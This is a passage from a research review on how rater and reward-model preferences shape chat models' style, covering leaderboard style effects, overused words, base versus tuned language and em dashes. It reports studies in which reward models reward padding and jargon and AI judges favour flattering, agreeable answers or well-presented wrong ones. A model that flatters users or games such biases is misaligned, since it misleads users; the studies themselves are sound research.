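Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so a preference for a style can affect a model's public standing. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The effect of +19% for headings, lists and bold text implies that the more formatted of two equally long answers wins about 59.5% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 67 points. In the data from Findeis and colleagues, the longer answer wins about 58% of the time, which corresponds to about 56 points. These estimates assume that style causes the whole association, but better models may also write longer and tidier answers.

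In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the Arena team introduced style control in *Does style matter?* to try to separate style from substance. Arena estimates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict. Length mattered far more than any of the formatting terms. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The team later added a control for sentiment, as Findeis and colleagues note.

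The adjustment can't fully recover how people would have voted without the influence of style, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason, such as including a step that the other answer omits. In that case, the adjustment removes some credit for substance. It also doesn't correct for most aspects of tone, since the original version had no terms for jokes or warmth.

Other preferences, such as a dislike of refusals, can change leaderboard scores as much. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes against refusals and recalculated the scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

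### People, prompts and pairs

The Reddit and PRISM datasets differ in almost every respect, not just in whose preferences they record, so the contrast between them doesn't show that Reddit users are fonder of jokes or that PRISM participants are more earnest. A participant who asks a chatbot about abortion may want a sober answer and still enjoy a joke about coffee.

MultiPref allows a comparison of different annotators on the same pairs of answers, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of more formal language for each set of judgements. It was 0.10 and 0.11 for the experts, 0.12 and 0.13 for the non-experts, and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. (Pooling all the human votes gave the 0.08 in the table.) Experts and non-experts both favoured formality, and they differed much less than Arena (0.03) and PRISM (0.17) did. This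 suggests that prompts and available answers account for a good part of the difference between datasets, although Arena's visitors may also differ from both groups of MultiPref annotators.

GPT-4 Turbo probably favors formality more strongly than the human annotators do. More consistent judging could also raise its formality figure, since random choices pull the measured strength toward zero. But greater consistency should have raised its verbosity figure too, and that was almost the same as the non-experts', at 0.38 against 0.37.

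What a preference dataset rewards also depends on how developers produce the candidate answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and they vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values. Those answers vary more in subject matter, such as luxury versus budget travel, and their style is fairly consistent, so annotators have little room to choose by tone.

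Averages also hide disagreement between annotators. The Community Alignment dataset records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each annotator's preferences. Prose does far worse than lists overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. No comparable estimate exists for humour, though annotators might disagree about it at least as much.

### Do annotators discourage play?

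The strength of humour, which combines how often the two answers differ in humour with how often the funnier one wins, is near zero. Humour differs between the answers in only 2% of MultiPref pairs, 5% of Arena pairs and 1% of PRISM pairs. When it does differ, the funnier answer wins about 73% of the time in MultiPref and 69% on Arena. In PRISM it wins 42% of the time, but there are only roughly 80 such pairs, too few to distinguish this result from an even split.

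Creativity shows a similar pattern, with more data. The two answers differ in creativity in 10 to 22% of pairs, and the more creative one wins 65 to 77% of the time, depending on the dataset. In Tülu 3, answers with a serious tone and no humour lose more often than they win, which suggests that seriousness isn't always safer. But some of those answers may have been responses to users who asked for something funny, and the judge was mostly an AI, so this is weak evidence about human taste.

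None of these figures proves that people chose the answers for their humour or originality, because the funnier answer may also have been longer or come from a better model. Only experiments that change one trait and hold the rest fixed can show whether that trait affected people's choices.

The labels are a further weakness. Findeis and colleagues compared the AI's labels with human ones, supplied by two of the team, for ten traits that did not include humour, friendliness, enthusiasm or creativity. For some of these, labels from a second AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, differed sharply from Gemini's. When both models compared answers from GPT-5.3 Chat with answers from the older GPT-4o, the strength of humour in the newer model's answers was 0.03 by Gemini's labels and 0.46 by Claude's. Strength can't exceed relevance, so Claude must have found a difference in humour in at least 46% of those pairs.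 Gemini may therefore have missed a lot of mild humour in the preference datasets too, and the win rates of 69% and 73% may apply only to jokes obvious enough for it to detect.

HH-RLHF annotators tend to reject a flippant joke that takes the place of advice, and PRISM participants tend to reject an informal, expressive tone in conversations that are often about serious subjects. But on Arena and in MultiPref, when one answer was noticeably funnier, people usually chose it, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that annotators dislike playfulness.

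Raters rarely faced such choices, though, and this may matter more for training than which option they picked. By Gemini's labels, about 200 in every 10,000 MultiPref pairs differ in humour, while about 9,600 differ in verbosity. A reward model trained on these pairs would therefore score a playful answer largely on traits that differ far more often than humour. It could lower the score of a one-line joke for being short and unformatted, even though raters who had a funnier option usually chose it.

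## Experiments on what raters and reward models prefer

In an existing preference dataset, two answers that differ in one trait usually differ in many others too. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, length, layout or agreeableness, researchers have made pairs of answers that are nearly identical except for that trait, then asked people or a reward model to choose. Others have given expert and ordinary readers the same pairs of literary passages to compare the two groups' preferences.

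### Do raters like the words that chat models overuse?

Chat models overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' preferences could be a cause. To list words that post-training might have encouraged, they first compared two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B Base and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They gave each model the first half of 9,853 medical paper abstracts from 2020, before chat models were common, and had it continue each one.

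In the resulting texts, which ran to more than two million words per model, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 125. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves. The list includes some odd words, such as "radar", which is there because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stuck to the subject. Because Llama 3's post-training included SFT and safety training as well as DPO, the list alone can't show which stage made "nuanced" more common.

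The second half of the study tested people's reactions. Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They dropped versions outside 90 to 110 words and any that used one of 21 well-known AI words such as "delve". They scored each word by dividing its percentage rise by 1,000, which gave "nuanced" 8.3 and "underscore" 2.8, and added up the word scores to get a score for each version. They then paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest and kept 30 pairs. The high-scoring versions had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring versions.

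AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there in which English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each person judged up to 20 of the pairs. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, they chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

### How firm the 52.4% is

Juzek and Ward discarded 46.8% of their participants. Of these, 158 had failed a check that told them, in the middle of the text, to click the left button, 18 had answered faster than anyone could read, and 11 had completed too few pairs. High exclusion rates are common in online experiments, and removing these people surely improved the data. But one explanation of the overused words is that hurried annotators treat them as a sign of quality. Removing the most hurried participants makes the experiment less like the annotation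 work it is meant to imitate, and could have hidden part of the effect.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main test (p < 0.01) treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which estimates the preference at 0.524. They report this as highly significant, but the test compares it with zero, and random choice would give 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the estimate 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. If there were no preference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

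The word "nuanced" was an exception. Readers chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off. But "nuanced" is the word whose use rose most, so if raters' tastes simply explained the vocabulary, readers should have favored it. Raters' tastes could still be the explanation if annotators liked the word before it became a mark of AI writing and readers have since come to dislike it.

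An earlier experiment found something similar with "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had surged in medical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. They had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one using several of these words and one avoiding them, and asked 201 people in India to choose between them. In the 15 pairs with "delve" in the first sentence, readers picked that version only about 42% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they picked the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split with about 300 ratings.

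In this experiment, ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" even when nothing in the study surpassed anything else, which could make an abstract worse regardless of what readers thought of the word. The researchers avoided this flaw in their 2025 experiment by selecting from versions that Llama had written freely.

The words that models favour also change from model to model. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words and the newer GPT-4o mini only 23 times, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward say "delves" may have declined because OpenAI intervened deliberately or because annotators grew tired of the word, but neither reason would explain why "underscores" became more common.

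### The annotator-dialect hypothesis

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that chat models use "delve" so often because they learned it from annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in the local English. Many people have repeated this explanation since. It can only be right if people who use the word more supplied much of the feedback, and if they passed on the habit by writing "delve" into example answers or by preferring answers that contained it.

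Companies do hire annotators in such countries. Many of the InstructGPT contractors OpenAI surveyed were Filipino or Bangladeshi. But the major companies disclose little about who judged answers for their later models, so outsiders can't tell how many of those annotators were Nigerian.

Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of matched text collections from different countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the national collections contain about a million words and "delve" appears only about twice per million words in general news text. At that rate, each collection would contain about two examples, and a dialect that used the word twice as often could easily go unnoticed.

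Neither preference experiment included a comparison group from Britain or the United States, so the 52.4% could reflect an African preference, a preference of young people who take online surveys, or one that most readers share. The Indian readers' dislike of "delve" doesn't support the dialect hypothesis, but Nigerian readers may differ from Indian ones, and the word was already notorious by then. The dialect explanation is possible, but so far no direct evidence supports it.

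Juzek and Ward propose two alternative explanations for the overused words. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before chat models appeared, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary before it became widespread. Or the rating task itself may be responsible, if people who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality.

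In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end. They passed over about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. This suggests that an answer's opening influences them more than its ending, though it doesn't show that they judged by vocabulary. The method may also have encouraged skipping, because reading through a moving window is slower than normal reading. If openings do have more influence, a friendly greeting would benefit, and annotators might miss a joke whose punchline is in the last line.

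Raters' preferences also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also choose between the same answers in pairs. The two methods disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, counting cases where one produced a tie and the other a winner. They tended to disagree when the answers were similar in quality. In some cases, people scored the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. A preference as small as 52.4% could therefore depend on how the question was asked as well as on who answered it.

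### When reward models and people disagree

Human choices usually affect a chat model through a reward model, which may not reproduce them faithfully. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, checked this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both texts would carry the marks GPT-4o leaves on anything it rewrites.

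Three people and four open reward models judged each of 100 pairs per trait. The people were paid participants in the United States and Britain, except for vagueness, where the questions were technical and three of the researchers judged the pairs. On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

Padding and jargon produced some of the clearest gaps between people and reward models. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But people and reward models agreed closely on lists, and both chose the structured version about nine times in ten. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of a trait in a response correlated with that response being chosen. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model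 and −0.12 for people.

The result for length seems to contradict the preference datasets, where longer answers usually win. This is probably because the longer answer in an ordinary pair often includes something useful that the shorter one lacks, whereas these rewrites added only length, as far as possible. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores for length itself will still do so when the extra words add nothing useful.

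The training data may have encouraged this kind of mistake. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind these reward models, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, and a list beat an answer that wasn't a list 65.5% of the time. Technical vocabulary may accompany real expertise in such data, and training on the choices alone doesn't separate the two. The data also combines several datasets and includes labels produced by AI models, so some of the preference for jargon may not have come from people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the choices as human.

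Reward models can also look more extreme than people because they are more consistent. A reward model that accurately reflects a 52.4% human preference for some wording would score answers with that wording 0.096 higher. Choosing between otherwise equal answers, it would then pick the favoured wording every time, while people would pick it 52.4% of the time. A high rate of choosing lists therefore doesn't prove that a reward model exaggerates human preferences. Consistency can't explain the results for padding, though, because the reward models leaned toward it while most people leaned away.

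The 39.4% figure probably overstates the problem, because the human verdicts were noisy. On average, 72% of a pair's judges agreed with the majority on length, and 74% on agreement with the user. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or slightly less if some declared ties. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with such noisy majorities. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is more trustworthy, since random voting would have moved the human figure toward 50%.

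Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs of answers in which the rejected answer had the unwanted trait. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. For lists and agreeableness, which the models had not overvalued before, disagreement rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Developers who want to correct a reward model this way first need to know how much of a trait people like.

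### Warmth, and the lack of a test for jokes

The test of agreeableness is also the closest thing to a controlled experiment on warmth. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. GPT-4o rewrote answers to validate the user's view and echo their language without overdoing it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred the agreeable version about half the time, and that reward models chose it at a similar rate.

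Unlike the human raters, the AI judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time when asked directly which was better. Developers who relied on such judges for preference data could end up with a more flattering model than if they had used these human raters. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy and AI judgements are biased.

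But agreement is only one form of warmth. An answer can disagree kindly or agree in a cold, formal tone. The experiment also covered only single replies, and people may come to like or resent an agreeable manner over a long conversation. Still, it suggests some caution about the earlier finding that friendlier answers win in MultiPref and PRISM, since they may win partly because of what else they contain.

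Controlled evidence on humour is harder to find. A direct test would add a joke to one of two equally helpful answers, keep the lengths equal and cover many kinds of request. The best available figures are the win rates of noticeably funnier answers in Arena and MultiPref, but those answers may have won for other reasons.

### Expert and ordinary readers of fiction

Researchers have shown the same literary texts to different kinds of reader. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style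 and an outline of what should happen.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three of the 28 writers then judged each pair of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. About 20 general readers, from a group of 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, also judged each pair blind.

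| | Expert readers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted AI judged better written than the human passage | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI judged better written | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement among readers, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among readers, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |

An agreement score of 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages in the first row are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the AI passage's odds of being chosen by the human passage's odds, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. Their figure of 0.13 for the experts therefore means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not 12%.

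*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges and examines the reasons that lay judges and experts gave for their preferences. Lay judges praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One found the sentences unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the theme, and they marked passages down for explaining too much.

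The lay judges' reasons are close to what the theory of typicality bias predicts. If judges often choose a text because it is "easier to follow", a model that learns from their choices will move toward smooth and familiar prose.

Fine-tuning on an author's books changed the experts' judgments without using preference data. This supervised training on good examples removed clichés, among other things. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts disliked those that the detector scored as more obviously artificial, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. General readers didn't penalise the detectable passages. If they were the annotators, their choices would do little to train a reward model to penalise the mannerisms that experts object to.

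The experts came from similar programmes and were comparing AI passages with work by their peers, so some of their agreement may reflect shared training. They also wrote short excerpts imitating other people's styles, which are weak evidence about plot or about what they would write in their own voices. The AI models in the experiment are several generations old, so the 27% is a poor guide to how experts would judge a current model.

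Other comparisons of expert and lay taste have found similar differences, but with less control over the texts. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, cared about themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. But no dataset had critics and lay readers judge the same stories, so the division could partly reflect differences in the stories and scoring methods.

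### Whether crowd ratings are a good target for creative work

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that researchers need experts for judgements of this kind. The agreement of 0.08 among general readers could mean that they were careless, but it could also mean that they had firm tastes that differed. Asking the same people about the same passages a few weeks later would help to tell these explanations apart, because only careless readers would contradict themselves.

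Marco and colleagues favour the second explanation, and argue that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. There is a good case for taking ordinary readers seriously, since most people who ask a chat model for a bedtime story or a wedding toast have no degree in creative writing, and neither do their audiences. A toast also benefits from being easy to follow. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as closer to the book-buying public than the experts are. They also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages, so the preference isn't limited to paid survey-takers.

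Experts do not have a fixed standard either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, according to whom American writing programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "find your voice" in the decades after. When they interviewed 21 of their expert writers after the experiment, one admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more original one.

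Ordinary readers don't seem to dislike originality, either. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) analysed 450 crowd votes on creative writing from Chatbot Arena and used an AI judge to score the novelty of each text's expressions. The crowd slightly preferred more novel texts, though the result was borderline significant (p = 0.054), and experts preferred them too. The judge also scored whether the expressions made sense in context, and this score was related to the crowd's votes but not to the experts' choices. Crowds and experts may therefore disagree less about novelty itself than about which unusual phrases work.

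Preference collapse is a larger problem. General readers preferred the prompted AI passages 57% of the time, and tuning could make nearly all of a model's stories follow that modest majority's taste. Using experts instead would not solve this, since they preferred the fine-tuned passages 58% of the time, and tuning would make their majority taste dominate in much the same way.

Pairwise ratings also miss the effect of repetition. A rater comparing two stories may see a simile for the first time and like it, while a regular user of the finished model may see it every week. Something similar probably happened with "delve", an unremarkable word until chat models made it common. Even if raters correctly pick the better passage each time, thousands of their choices could train a model whose stories they would soon tire of.

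## How the language of base and tuned models differs

Outsiders can measure how much tuning changed the language of open models such as Meta's Llama, because the developers release both a base model and a tuned version. Researchers usually give both versions the opening of a human-written text, have them continue it, and compare the results with what the person wrote next.

### Grammar and vocabulary

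In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) compared human writing with text from base and tuned models, using two collections of 12,000 English texts each. One collection combines academic articles, news, old fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. The other samples eight registers from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Given roughly the first 500 words of each text, six models wrote about 500 more. Four were versions of Llama 3, in two sizes, each with and without tuning. The others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offers only in tuned form. The researchers dropped texts for which any model gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290 in the first collection and 9,615 in the second.

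They then counted 66 grammatical features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how registers differ. These are some of the rates in the first collection, with each model's rate as a percentage of the human one:

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B tuned | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, Bryan...") | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
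| Nominalisations ("development", "justification") | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Words of the same kind joined by "and" | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| Hedges | 1.3 | 92% | 67% | 63% |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |
| Second-person pronouns | 15.7 | 110% | 81% | 52% |

The tuned models write dense prose with many nouns, despite instructions to keep the style, tone and diction of the original. The base models, which received only the text, stay closer to human rates on most features. Model size makes little difference.

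Tuning doesn't make the language uniformly more formal, though. GPT-4o uses far fewer contractions than people do, while the tuned Llama uses even more than its base model, which already uses more than people do. The tuned 70B model is closer to the human rate than its base model on about a third of the 66 features, including first-person pronouns and the present tense.

The vocabulary changes are larger. GPT-4o uses "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the tuned 70B Llama uses "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models' most overused words are mostly names and oddities. The smaller base model overuses "Deborah" largely because a single text repeats it 308 times. The tuned 70B model uses some obscenities less than 2% as often as people do, probably because of safety training, but harmless casual words such as "yep" and "ok" have become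 about as rare.

Reinhart and colleagues also tested how accurately classifiers could distinguish each model's writing from human writing. A simple classifier that adds up evidence from each feature was right about 75% of the time for base models, 91 to 93% for the tuned Llamas and 95 to 97% for the GPT models. A more flexible classifier, which can also use combinations of features, was right about 93% of the time even for base models. Base models therefore use most features about as often as people do, but combine them differently.

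Commercial AI detectors show a much larger gap. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared continuations of similar length in five genres, from scientific abstracts to fiction. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as AI writing but only 9.2% of the base models'. Developers probably train such detectors mostly on chat model output, so these figures are better read as a measure of resemblance to that output. Anand and colleagues also used an AI judge to remove broken base-model texts, so the figure for base models describes their more coherent writing.

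In the same study, the researchers started at each word and measured the longest run of words that also appears in a huge collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, the average run was longest in human writing, shorter in base-model writing and shortest in tuned-model writing. This result fits poorly with the simplest form of the typicality theory, in which tuning favours whatever the base model was already likely to write. If that were so, tuned models should rely more than base models on stock phrases from the web. The theory could still fit the result if tuning first moves the model into an assistant's register, which was rare on the web before 2023, and then favours the most typical phrases within it.

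Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disagrees that tuning is to blame. He counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", in four pairs of base and tuned models, and found no statistically significant difference within any pair in how far the two models departed from human text. But the test is weak, since it found no significant difference even for OLMo-1B (p = 0.26), where the average feature appeared at 8 times its human rate in the base model and 105 times in the tuned one. The average is also a poor summary, because the tuned model's headings, at about 2,100 times their human rate, contribute 87 of the 105. More usefully, Mahapatra points out that base models have odd habits too, partly because people ask them for explanatory prose, which differs from most of their training text.

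### Six dimensions of register

A list of 66 features doesn't show readily whether a text sounds like a conversation or a report. Biber found that features rise and fall together, and grouped them into six dimensions:

- involved or informational (a chat with a friend, or an encyclopedia entry)
- narrative or non-narrative
- dependent on the situation or explicit in what it refers to ("over there", or the full name of a place)
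- openly persuasive or neutral
- abstract or non-abstract
- elaborated on the spot, as in speech, or tightly integrated

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to rank models. They split texts from a corpus of contemporary British English in two, had each model continue the first part, and calculated how far the continuation's score on each dimension was from that of the real second part. People also change style within a text, and the second parts here were noticeably more informational than the first. The benchmark therefore divides a model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. If b₁ to b₆ are the six results, the overall score is

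B = √(b₁² + b₂² + ... + b₆²),

and a lower score means a closer imitation. A standard error shrinks as a corpus grows, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that a model strays 40 times as far as a human writer. The scores are better for ranking models on one corpus than for comparing languages, although the researchers also compare English with Czech.

Most models made the English texts more informational, more explicit and less abstract. They imitated narrative style fairly well. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the best overall score, with an average shift about as small as the difference between the two human parts.

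The older base model davinci-002, from OpenAI, also did very well, particularly on explicit reference, where most other models failed. Milička and colleagues also value it because, by their account, it is the last model trained without text from earlier language models. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. More recent base models may have learned some of their style from chatbots. But davinci-002 also had significant shifts on three dimensions, so even a base model without that influence doesn't write exactly as people do.

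The averages don't show how much the shifts vary by genre. Between the text-completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the shifts on the first two dimensions occurred mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, while news and academic writing changed little. The completion version had also been through RLHF, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but it suggests that an assistant's style changes writing most in genres that least resemble an assistant's usual work. In one memoir about hope, Llama's base model continued in the writer's hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

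The system prompt also had a large effect on style. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, it wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had no consistent effect.

Human-written examples in the prompt may not be enough to undo the shift. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven tuned models in five registers, and none matched the human distribution of features, even with up to three examples.

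### Does tuning change only the surface?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the theory that post-training mostly teaches style. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

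The researchers' choice of those examples shows how much of a model's tone can come from SFT. They wanted the style of a helpful assistant, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. Popular Reddit answers tended to be witty or sarcastic, so they selected Reddit examples by hand. They often began the answers they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question. A model trained on this data would learn to be serious and polite even if raters never penalized jokes.

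Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

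For Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and only 7.8% were shifted. Most shifted tokens set the manner of the answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry", or the start of "Remember" before a closing piece of advice. Facts usually appeared at unshifted positions. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and then faded.

Two other pairs, in which the tuned models had been through only SFT, showed a similar pattern and many of the same words, so it is hard to attribute those words to preference tuning specifically. Lin and colleagues also produced much of the effect without training, by giving base models a system prompt and three examples that affirmed the question, listed detailed points and ended with a summary. The resulting answers matched or beat those of some tuned models in their evaluation, which shows that the base models could already write in the assistant's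 manner.

But the method understates the difference in two ways. First, the base model has to continue an answer that the tuned model began, and after "Thank you for asking!" it will naturally carry on in the same tone. One early token can decide whether the answer is a pun or a list, and everything after it may count as unshifted. Second, the ranking doesn't reflect how probable the top choice is. Suppose tuning raises a model's most common coffee joke from 40% of its answers to 64%. If each joke's first token is as probable as the joke itself, the most common joke's first token ranks first both before and after tuning, so its position counts as unshifted even though the model has become much more repetitive.

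A change that shifts few tokens isn't necessarily superficial. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a rule checks the answer. One method left token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another did so at more than 98%. Training for correct answers can therefore alter as few tokens as training for a friendly manner.

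*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested whether abilities stop improving as early as style does, by fine-tuning models on growing numbers of maths problems and multi-step questions. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning kept improving with more examples. The format was a set layout of smaller questions and answers, so the result doesn't show that warmth or humour can be learned as quickly.

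They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the copy with task training, so it didn't always favour chat style. Still, the maths result shows that an AI judge can often mistake a well-presented answer for a correct one.

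More recent work disputes what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have used the term for three different claims, about training on few examples, changing few parameters and using only a prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models' internal workings as they answered questions about texts. Post-training had changed weights in the early layers and affected how the models used a text to answer a question, sometimes making their judgements worse. It therefore changed more than the final choice of words. The hypothesis holds up better as a claim that models can learn style from little data than as a claim that post-training changes only style.

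### The em dash as a test case

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. If the pattern came from pretraining, base models should show it too, and if it came from raters' preferences, it should appear or grow during tuning.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that pretraining and RLHF both contribute to chat models' use of em dashes. Much pretraining text contains markdown, a way of formatting text with symbols, in which dashes mark list items and dividing lines. Freeburg argues that models learn from this to use dashes as boundaries between ideas. Asking a model for plain prose removes the headings and bullet points, but em dashes remain because they are also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg suggests that RLHF then amplifies the habit because raters like prose that seems clear and well organised.

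To test this, Freeburg had twelve tuned models write essays on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. In a later run, four of the models were also told not to use em dashes. Some of the rates per 1,000 words in the main test were:

| Model | Free | No markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
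| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

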